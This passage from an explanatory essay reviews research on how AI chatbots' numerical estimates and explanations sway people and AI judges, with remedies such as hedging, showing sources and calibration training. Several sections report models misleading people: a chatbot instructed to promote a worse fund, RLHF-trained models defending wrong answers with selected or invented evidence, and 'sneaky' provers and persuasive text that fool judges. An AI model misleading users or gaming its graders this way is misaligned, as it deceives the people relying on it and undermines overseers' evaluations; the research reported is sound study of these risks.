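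Signal detection analysis of these results separates how well people could tell whether the promoted fund was the better one (d′) from how willing they were to choose it (c, where lower values mean more willing). People who chose alone had a d′ of about 0.70 and a c of 0, since nobody was promoting either fund to them. With the neutral chatbot, d′ was about 0.73 and c was about −0.77. The conversation made people much more willing to choose the promoted fund, but hardly changed how well they could judge it.

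The averages combine two different groups. Only 28.1% of people who had invested small amounts chose the better fund without advice, and good advice from the neutral chatbot raised this to 74.4%. Among those who had invested larger amounts, 87.7% chose well without advice, perhaps because they looked for the lower percentage fee, which happened to be right for them. Bad advice from the same chatbot cut this to 48.4%, so it misled many people who would probably have chosen well on their own.

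The transcripts don't show that numerical arguments were responsible. The researchers had told the chatbots to use no more than three short sentences and to avoid calculations unless someone asked for a simple one. The chatbots argued from the fees in 90.8% of conversations, compared with 80.5% for human advisers, but fee arguments had no reliable link with success, and an adviser can mention a low fee without calculating anything. The instructions for analysing the conversations included recording whether each one contained a relevant calculation and how sophisticated it was, but Greubel and colleagues report no results for either.

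They did find that the promoted fund won more often in conversations that GPT-5 mini, this time acting as a judge, rated as more persuasive. The chatbots averaged 6.2 out of 9 and the human advisers 4.7. The rating combines clarity, confidence, tone and much else, so we can't tell from it which of these mattered.

Doing the calculation would have been the best defence here, because the fees and payments were known, unlike most inputs to the dog-walking estimate. Anyone who compared 43.68 with 42.68 could have seen that the advice was wrong.

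### Training for approval

The chatbot in the fund experiment misled people because the researchers told it to. Training could also make a model misleading without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The model being trained then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters can't tell whether an answer is right, they can only reward answers that seem right.

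Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer from models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The models answered questions about a long text or wrote computer programs. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. In the question task, the trained models learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence.

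Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a more encouraging result in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They tried to make solutions to school maths problems easier to check, in repeated rounds:

1. A small model learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. A larger model learned to write correct solutions that the small model would accept.
3. The larger model also learned, in a "sneaky" role, to write wrong solutions that the small model would accept.
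4. The small model trained again on the new solutions.

As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky ones. The same procedure therefore made right answers clearer and wrong ones more convincing. The helpful model improved because it was rewarded for being correct as well as convincing, and trainers can give that reward only if they know the right answers. They know them for school maths, but in most cities nobody knows what share of dog owners use a dog walker.

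Both experiments used models that are now old, and chatbot training has changed a good deal since. The experiments show that approval can mislead people under particular conditions, but not how often it does so today.

### Could approval reward exact numbers?

Suppose raters compare two answers to the dog-walking question, $592,207 and "about $600,000", and cannot check either. If they take the exact figure as a sign of knowledge, as people often do with human advisers, they will choose it slightly more often. The reward model will then learn to score exact figures higher, and the chatbot will learn to produce more of them.

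Even a slight preference could have a large effect. A common way of training reward models assumes that

P(exact answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

where g is the difference between the two answers' rewards. If raters choose the exact answer 55% of the time, g is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The chatbot's training then balances reward against staying close to its original behaviour. In the usual version of this method, the ideal result multiplies the odds of an exact answer by e^(g/β), where β measures how strongly training holds the model to its old habits.

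With β at 0.1, the odds of an exact figure rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that gave one 20% of the time would now do so about 65% of the time. But if raters chose the exact answer only 45% of the time, the share of exact figures would fall from 20% to about 3%.

The result therefore depends heavily on whether raters prefer more or less exact answers, and the evidence on this is mixed. In some consumer studies, people responded well to precise information from AI, but visitors to the mock cancer website found decimals slightly less believable. The calculation also assumes that the two answers differ only in exactness, that training reaches its ideal result, and that raters haven't been told to penalise false precision.

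No published study appears to have tested whether training on human approval makes a model's figures more exact. Wen and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong answers, but didn't examine this question. To test it directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same ratings, with any effect of exactness removed from one set, and compare the number of digits in their estimates. Without such a test, other causes are hard to rule out. For example, training on maths problems rightly rewards exact answers, since 41 is wrong when the answer is 42, and the habit could carry over to estimates.

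### AI judges and plausible explanations

Developers increasingly use AI models as well as people to grade other models' answers. They use these AI judges' grades to compare systems and as rewards in training. If the judges favor plausible text, the models trained on their grades may learn to produce it.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 judges on questions about images, such as which country in a chart ended with the second-lowest output per person. The judges saw the image, the question, a proposed answer and an explanation, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The researchers changed only the explanation, which was an ordinary justification, the step-by-step reasoning that a model had written with the answer, or an argument that used a particular persuasion technique.

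| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.7% | 57.6% | 19.1 points |
| Ordinary justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | 17.1 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% | 16.9 points |
| Persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% | 17.3 points |

On average, every kind of explanation made the judges more willing to accept answers, and none clearly changed their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations written to persuade worked no better than ordinary justifications. At these rates, if 80% of the answers a judge sees are right, an answer it accepts is right 84% of the time when it comes without a justification and 83% of the time when it comes with one.

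Text made the judges more accepting only when it supported the answer given, though it didn't have to match the image. A generic paragraph that could have accompanied any answer made them slightly less accepting, and reasoning taken from a different question made them much less accepting.

Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from persuasive arguments. They could correctly answer 93% of a set of easy questions themselves. On these questions, they rejected 84% of the wrong answers when there was no explanation, but 77% when there was a persuasive argument.

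Results varied widely among judges. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, rejected 40.6% of wrong answers without an explanation and 17.7% with an ordinary one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna also rejected more wrong answers when it saw an explanation. The researchers had set the commercial models to reason as little as possible, so they might do better with their usual settings.

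One of the 41 persuasion techniques, taken from Hackenburg and colleagues' work, was to pack the argument with information. It lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 14.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 12.7 for all the techniques. It was among the most effective, but threats did slightly better, and the techniques that worked best on one judge often did less well on another. The information could be about anything in the image, so the result doesn't show whether numbers in particular are persuasive.

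### Do AI judges favour numerical detail?

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They had a model rewrite pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. To test for what they call concreteness bias, the model added specific details to the worse answer and removed them from the better one. In their illustration, the better answer correctly says that 0.9 is greater than 0.11. The worse one writes the numbers as 0.90 and 0.110, and adds that the second is larger by 0.20.

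The researchers then measured how often each judge's correct verdicts became wrong after the rewriting. The rate was 45.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10.0% for DeepSeek-R1, 5.6% for o4-mini and 1.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For seven reward models, whose scores are used directly in training, it ranged from 7.8% to 38.2%. Some reward models could therefore encourage a chatbot to add details whether or not they are correct, which is one way that rewarding approval could lead to exact-looking figures.

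The study by Zhou and colleagues is weak evidence about numbers in particular, because the details included technical terms as well as figures. Removing details from the better answer could also have made it actually worse. To guard against this, they had another model check that the original preference still held, but that model was itself an AI judge.

Some of the verdicts probably also changed by chance. Across all 12 biases in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right.

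Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three other features that can make an answer look reliable. Wrong answers had invented citations, confident wording or professional formatting, while right answers were plain or hesitant. The table shows how often each judge still chose the right answer.

| Judge | Invented citations | Confident wording | Professional formatting |
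|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 92.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |

The formatting test is the closest to a test of a table of working, since the wrong solutions had equations and headings for each step. The formatting had little effect, perhaps because the questions were maths problems that the judges could check. The judges did much worse in the test of invented citations, which used questions of general fact. However, the study includes no results for the same answers without the formatting or citations, so some of the errors may have nothing to do with presentation.

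They also had each judge review its own verdicts for bias. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected only 28 of its 106 mistakes about invented citations. In a typical failure, its review identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still described the verdict as unbiased. Warning the model about such citations before it judged corrected 62 of the 106.

A test can mislead if only the wrong answers have the suspicious feature. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) added invented citations to the better answer in some pairs and to the worse one in others. They tested seven language models and eight typed decision models, which are cheaper judges that output a probability for each option and no text.

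A typical decision model chose the better answer 66% of the time when neither answer had a citation. Its accuracy rose to 81% when only the worse answer had one and fell to 41% when only the better answer did. The model was avoiding the cited answer whether it was better or worse, so the higher accuracy did not reflect better judgement. Newer language models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, also tended to choose the better answer less often when it had an invented citation.

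This seems to conflict with the trouble Yin and colleagues' judges had with citations, but the wrong answers in that study also contained scholarly jargon, and the questions were designed around common misconceptions. Preferences can also reverse between generations of models. Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padded answers, while the 2026 language models marked them down. An older judge's preference for numerical detail may therefore have disappeared or reversed in a newer one.

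None of these tests isolates the effect of numerical detail. The earlier experiment in which statistics made models favour the least trusted source doesn't either, because it added a description of the method at the same time. A test that did would be easy to run on AI judges, which could compare thousands of pairs such as $592,207 and "about $1.8 million" without any human participants. The exact figure should be the better estimate in half the pairs and the worse one in the rest, so that a judge that always chose the exact figure, or always the rounded one, would be right only half the time.

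## What helps people give such estimates the right weight?

A warning on every AI answer could reduce overreliance just by making people reject more answers, both right and wrong. That may help if most of the answers are wrong, but a good remedy helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, so it lowers acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones.

### Rewriting the dog-walking answer

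A model could round its figures to what the evidence supports, mark each input as looked up or guessed, and show how much the total depends on each one. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that its guesses for dog ownership, walks and price are each good to within a factor of about 1.2, but the share of owners who use a walker is good only to within a factor of 4. The answer could then read:

> Households in the city probably spend about $600,000 a week on dog walking, but anything from $150,000 to $2.5 million is plausible. I looked up the number of households and guessed everything else. I'm least sure how many dog owners pay for a walker. Asking a few local walkers about their clients would improve this estimate most.

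The table of working would change too:

| Input | Value | Where it came from | Total if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households in the city | 520,000 | Looked up | – |
| Share that own a dog | 40% (33% to 48%) | Guessed | $520,000 to $750,000 |
| Share of dog owners that use a paid walker | 6% (1.5% to 24%) | Guessed | $160,000 to $2.5 million |
| Walks per week for each of them | 2.5 (2 to 3) | Guessed | $500,000 to $750,000 |
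| Price of a walk | $20 ($17 to $24) | Guessed | $530,000 to $750,000 |

The last column shows where the owner should spend an afternoon of research. The owner can also use it to replace the estimate with a simpler question. If the business needs a market of at least $300,000 a week, the other inputs imply that about 3% of dog owners must use a walker. The owner may find it easier to judge whether the share is above 3% than to estimate it.

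The ranges are guesses as well. Models tend to make them too narrow, and conformal correction can't fix this for a one-off question. Gaertig and Simmons found that a range can also make people slightly more willing to follow advice.

Nobody appears to have tested how users respond to estimates that are both rounded and labelled, or to being shown which input matters most. For rounding and labelling, the closest experiments blurred or highlighted the doubtful parts of an answer.

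### Blurring and highlighting doubtful details

In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) asked 148 people at their own company, IBM, to read AI-written biographies of little-known people. About 43% of the facts in the original biographies were wrong. Each participant read four biographies in one of five versions and, after each biography, judged whether a statement about the person was correct. They could check Wikipedia before answering.

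| Version of the biography | Trust in the AI, out of 5 | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.22 | 78% |
| Wrong details highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| Correct details highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
| Wrong details removed | 3.87 | 86% |
| Wrong details made vague | 3.87 | 90% |

The vague version changed a claim that someone moved to Paris in 1950 to one that they moved to another country in the 1950s. People trusted the AI more when it left out the errors or made them vague, and this was justified because those biographies no longer contained false statements. They also judged more statements correctly than people who saw the errors highlighted, but the improvement over the original version was not statistically significant.

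This was close to a best case for blurring, because human annotators had already identified the wrong facts and the researchers corrected the vague wording by hand. A model that guesses 6% has no such information about whether the figure is wrong.

Blurring a date also differs from rounding an estimate. "The 1950s" is true if the person moved in 1953, but "about $600,000" is still wrong if the city spends $250,000. The vague biographies are more like an answer of "$150,000 to $2.5 million", which is true whether the city spends $250,000 or $600,000. The experiment is therefore better evidence for wide ranges than for rounding.

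The highlighting result is a reason to be cautious about labelling inputs as guessed. The highlights marked exactly the facts that were wrong, yet people who saw them did worst. They also opened the Wikipedia page less often than people who saw the original (37% of the time versus 58%), although this difference could be due to chance. Some may have taken the orange highlighting as emphasis. The word "guessed" is harder to misread, but only a test could show whether people act on it.

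Bo and colleagues also tested highlighting on the logic questions and jars of chickpeas and jellybeans described earlier. They coloured words in GPT-4o's advice that the model had generated with low confidence. Other participants saw either a disclaimer or advice that left them to work out the final answer. The table shows how often people followed advice that was better than their own first answer, and how often they followed advice that was no better. For the jars, people count as following the advice if they moved their estimate more than halfway towards it.

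| Change to the advice | Logic: followed better advice | Logic: followed other advice | Jars: followed better advice | Jars: followed other advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the logic questions, highlighting reduced overreliance by 18 points but reduced useful reliance by 14. It made little difference on the jars by this measure. People who saw it also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

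One likely problem is that the colours showed the probability the model gave each word, not how reliable its estimate of a quantity was. The stronger colour marked words the model had given less than about a 37% chance. A model could be almost certain to write that a chickpea is 1 cm across, because that is the usual round figure, even if it could not judge the size of the chickpeas in the photograph.

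### Disclaimers

The disclaimer in the same experiment was one sentence telling people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. On the logic questions, it widened the gap between how often people followed better advice and how often they followed other advice from 10 points to 27. Bo and colleagues compared the two rates as a ratio, and the disclaimer was the only change that reliably improved that ratio.

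That result is fragile. The experiment used only two logic questions, and the disclaimer's improvement was barely significant (p = 0.04) in one of 12 comparisons of this ratio. For the jars, where the advice was calculated from guesses, the gap hardly changed.

In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a different disclaimer on 508 adults in Germany in October 2023. Everyone read a conversation in which a chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half had first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality. The disclaimer made no significant difference to how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information, and their existing attitudes to chatbots mattered far more.

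Fifty-five percent of participants failed a check on whether they had noticed the information about data sources, but excluding them did not change the result. Greussing and colleagues suggest that the warning may have been too general. With a more specific note, such as "the 6% is a guess", readers at least know what to check.

Everything the chatbot wrote was correct, so the experiment could not show whether a disclaimer helps people reject errors. If the disclaimer had lowered trust, people would have trusted correct information less.

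### Expressions of doubt

Doubt expressed within an answer has a clearer effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers that began with various phrases:

| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
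| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied less on answers worded with "I'm pretty sure" than on those worded with "I would answer", which makes no claim about confidence. A developer could therefore make people much more or less likely to accept an answer by changing a few words. Changing the wording helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it matches how likely the answer is to be right.

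An AI's expressions of doubt can also help by prompting people to check its answers. Do and Geyer cite an earlier experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced overreliance and improved people's judgements. The 404 participants answered yes-or-no medical questions, and most had help from an AI search engine that was right half the time. In one group, a random half of the AI's answers began with a first-person expression of doubt. People in this group answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% when the AI never expressed doubt. Impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but" had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

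The doubt was expressed at random, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. It probably helped by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. People without any AI, nearly all of whom searched for themselves, did slightly better still, at 74.2%. Someone who reads "I'm not sure" in an estimate of dog-walking spending may search and find nothing, so the phrase could lower their trust without improving their judgement.

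*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park) examined whether expressed doubt leads people to check an answer. Participants opened the cited source for 70% of answers that began "I'm not sure" and 30% of answers that didn't. The pilot study had only six participants, so one or two unusual people could have produced much of the difference.

Its other results are harder to interpret. The published averages imply that people who did not open the source accepted nearly all answers with irrelevant sources but only about 62% of answers with relevant ones. Without looking at the source, they should have had little reason to treat the two so differently. Sohn and colleagues also report how often people accepted answers based on whether the source was relevant, but not based on whether the answer was right.

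### Showing the evidence

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of supporting information. They gave 162 people facts that an AI had apparently extracted from science articles, such as where a study took place, and asked whether each fact was correct. On average, 70% of the facts were correct. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

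People accepted 71.5% of the facts with the full article, 64.7% with the paragraphs and 86.5% with the explanation. Combined with their overall accuracy, these figures give approximate rates for right and wrong facts:

| Supporting information | Right facts accepted | Wrong facts accepted | Average time per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 33 seconds |
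| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 25 seconds |

The paragraphs saved time and kept the gap in acceptance between right and wrong facts at about 65 points. With explanations, the gap shrank to 39 points, partly because acceptance of right facts was already near its maximum. People's ability to tell right facts from wrong ones, measured by d′, fell only from about 2.0 with the full article to 1.8 with an explanation, so the explanations mainly made people more willing to accept facts. People who saw explanations also put more trust in the AI that had extracted the facts.

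The experiment may exaggerate the danger of explanations, because participants had good reason to believe they were reading an independent check. Irons and colleagues told them that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they instructed that AI to justify the answer. But someone who asks a chatbot "are you sure?" may also get a justification that looks like a check.

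Links to sources also helped in the earlier experiment with the fictional AI Theta, where they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. For the dog-walking estimate, the model could show the census line that gives 520,000 households. It would have no source to show for the 6%, and readers might notice that guess more if the space for its source were blank than if a paragraph explained why 6% is reasonable.

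When a fact required combining information from several parts of an article, people appeared less accurate with the three paragraphs than with the full text, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A reader who sees only a sentence about dog ownership may miss a note that the survey covered the whole country.

### Making people think first

Another approach is to change what readers do before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three ways of making people think, called "cognitive forcing functions". People had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The 199 people in the analysis looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

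| Condition | Chose correctly when the AI was right | Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | About 40% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | About 72% | 8% | 64% |
| Made to think first | About 67% | 27% | 48% |

Making people think seems to have helped them tell the AI's right suggestions from its wrong ones. It reduced reliance on wrong suggestions by 16 points, but lowered correct choices by only about 5 points when the AI was right. Overall accuracy hardly changed (57% compared with 56%) because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. The figures for when the AI was right are rough calculations from the published averages.

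The three methods didn't differ reliably, so the study doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. On the cases the AI got wrong, people who had to think still did much worse than people with no AI.

The owner of the dog-walking business could write down a guess for each input before asking the model. Someone who guessed that 2% of dog owners pay for a walker would notice that the model's estimate was 6% and might ask about it. This is less useful if the business owner has no idea what to guess, and it takes effort that most people asking a chatbot are trying to avoid.

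Bo and colleagues also made people think, by leaving out the final answer, but participants then had to do the final division, the one step they could trust the model to get right. Participants spent much longer on the advice and followed good and bad estimates equally often. The rate of following good advice fell from 80% to 45%, which Bo and colleagues report as not statistically significant. That is hard to reconcile with about 100 people per group and may be a misprint. Asking readers to supply the 6% themselves would instead direct their effort to the weakest part of the estimate.

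Readers can also consider arguments for both sides. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and people first estimated how likely each was to be correct. Half then read a model's arguments for both answers, and everyone discussed the question with a chatbot before giving a final probability. People knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its own guess was correct on three of each person's four questions.

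The researchers used log odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, to measure how far people moved towards the model's guess. People who had read both arguments moved by 1.07 on average, compared with 1.60 for the others. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 74% after the smaller shift and about 83% after the larger one.

The arguments clearly made people less inclined to follow the model, but there is less evidence that they helped people tell its right guesses from its wrong ones. Their effect on how far people moved toward the model's guess did not reliably depend on whether the guess was right. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often than the others, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall, their final answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments had no reliable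 effect on accuracy. Always accepting the model's guess would have given 75%.

The arguments also made people's final probabilities less accurate. This is understandable when the model is right three times out of four, because anything that makes people rely less on its guess will usually lead them away from the correct answer. Like the arguments for and against exam answers in Palod and colleagues' study, the method may be more useful when a model is often wrong.

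Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model's original guess was wrong. In 40 of them, people had got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced together the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. The owner could try this by asking separately how many regular clients a typical walker has and how many walkers work in the city. If the answers imply 3,000 customers and the table implies 12,000, at least one of the guesses is wrong. If they agree, that is weaker evidence that the guesses are right, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

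### Training models to state their uncertainty

Remedies for readers would work better if a model's stated confidence were accurate. Developers can train for this by scoring the confidence as well as the answer. Suppose a model gives a probability p that its guess is within a factor of 2 of the truth. A common rule, the Brier score, gives a penalty of (1 − p)² if the guess is within that range and p² if it isn't. If the real chance is q, the average penalty is:

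q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q, so the model gets the lowest average penalty by stating the real chance. If the guess has a 60% chance of being good enough, claiming 60% gives an average penalty of 0.24, and claiming 90% gives 0.33.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still not help readers choose between its estimates. This happens if half of its estimates are good and it attaches 50% confidence to all of them. The second term, q(1 − q), rewards a model for separating good estimates from bad ones. If the model can sort its estimates into some that are 90% likely to be good and others that are 10% likely, the average penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

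This kind of training requires questions with known answers, and good calibration on those may not carry over to questions about dog walking. Readers also have to be able to use the result. In Steyvers and colleagues' simulation, knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help people find a better one.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish rules about how their models should express uncertainty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. Thezvi's outline of an earlier version, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, includes the headings "Express uncertainty" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". A model that followed both would tell the owner that the 6% is a guess. Both are guidelines, the kind of rule that other instructions can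 override most easily, while the rule against lying ranks higher.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats calibration as part of honesty, so Claude should not convey more or less confidence than it has.

These documents state what the companies want, which may differ from what their models do. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call OpenAI's Spec a "north star" and write that the company is still working to bring its systems closer to it. They introduce tests of how well models follow the Spec.

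In independent tests of numerical estimates by Hobor and colleagues, the models' 95% ranges missed the true value more than half the time, far above the expected 5%. Those models gave ranges only because the researchers asked for them. No published study seems to have measured how often a chatbot says which of its numbers are guesses when it answers an ordinary question, such as the one about dog walking.
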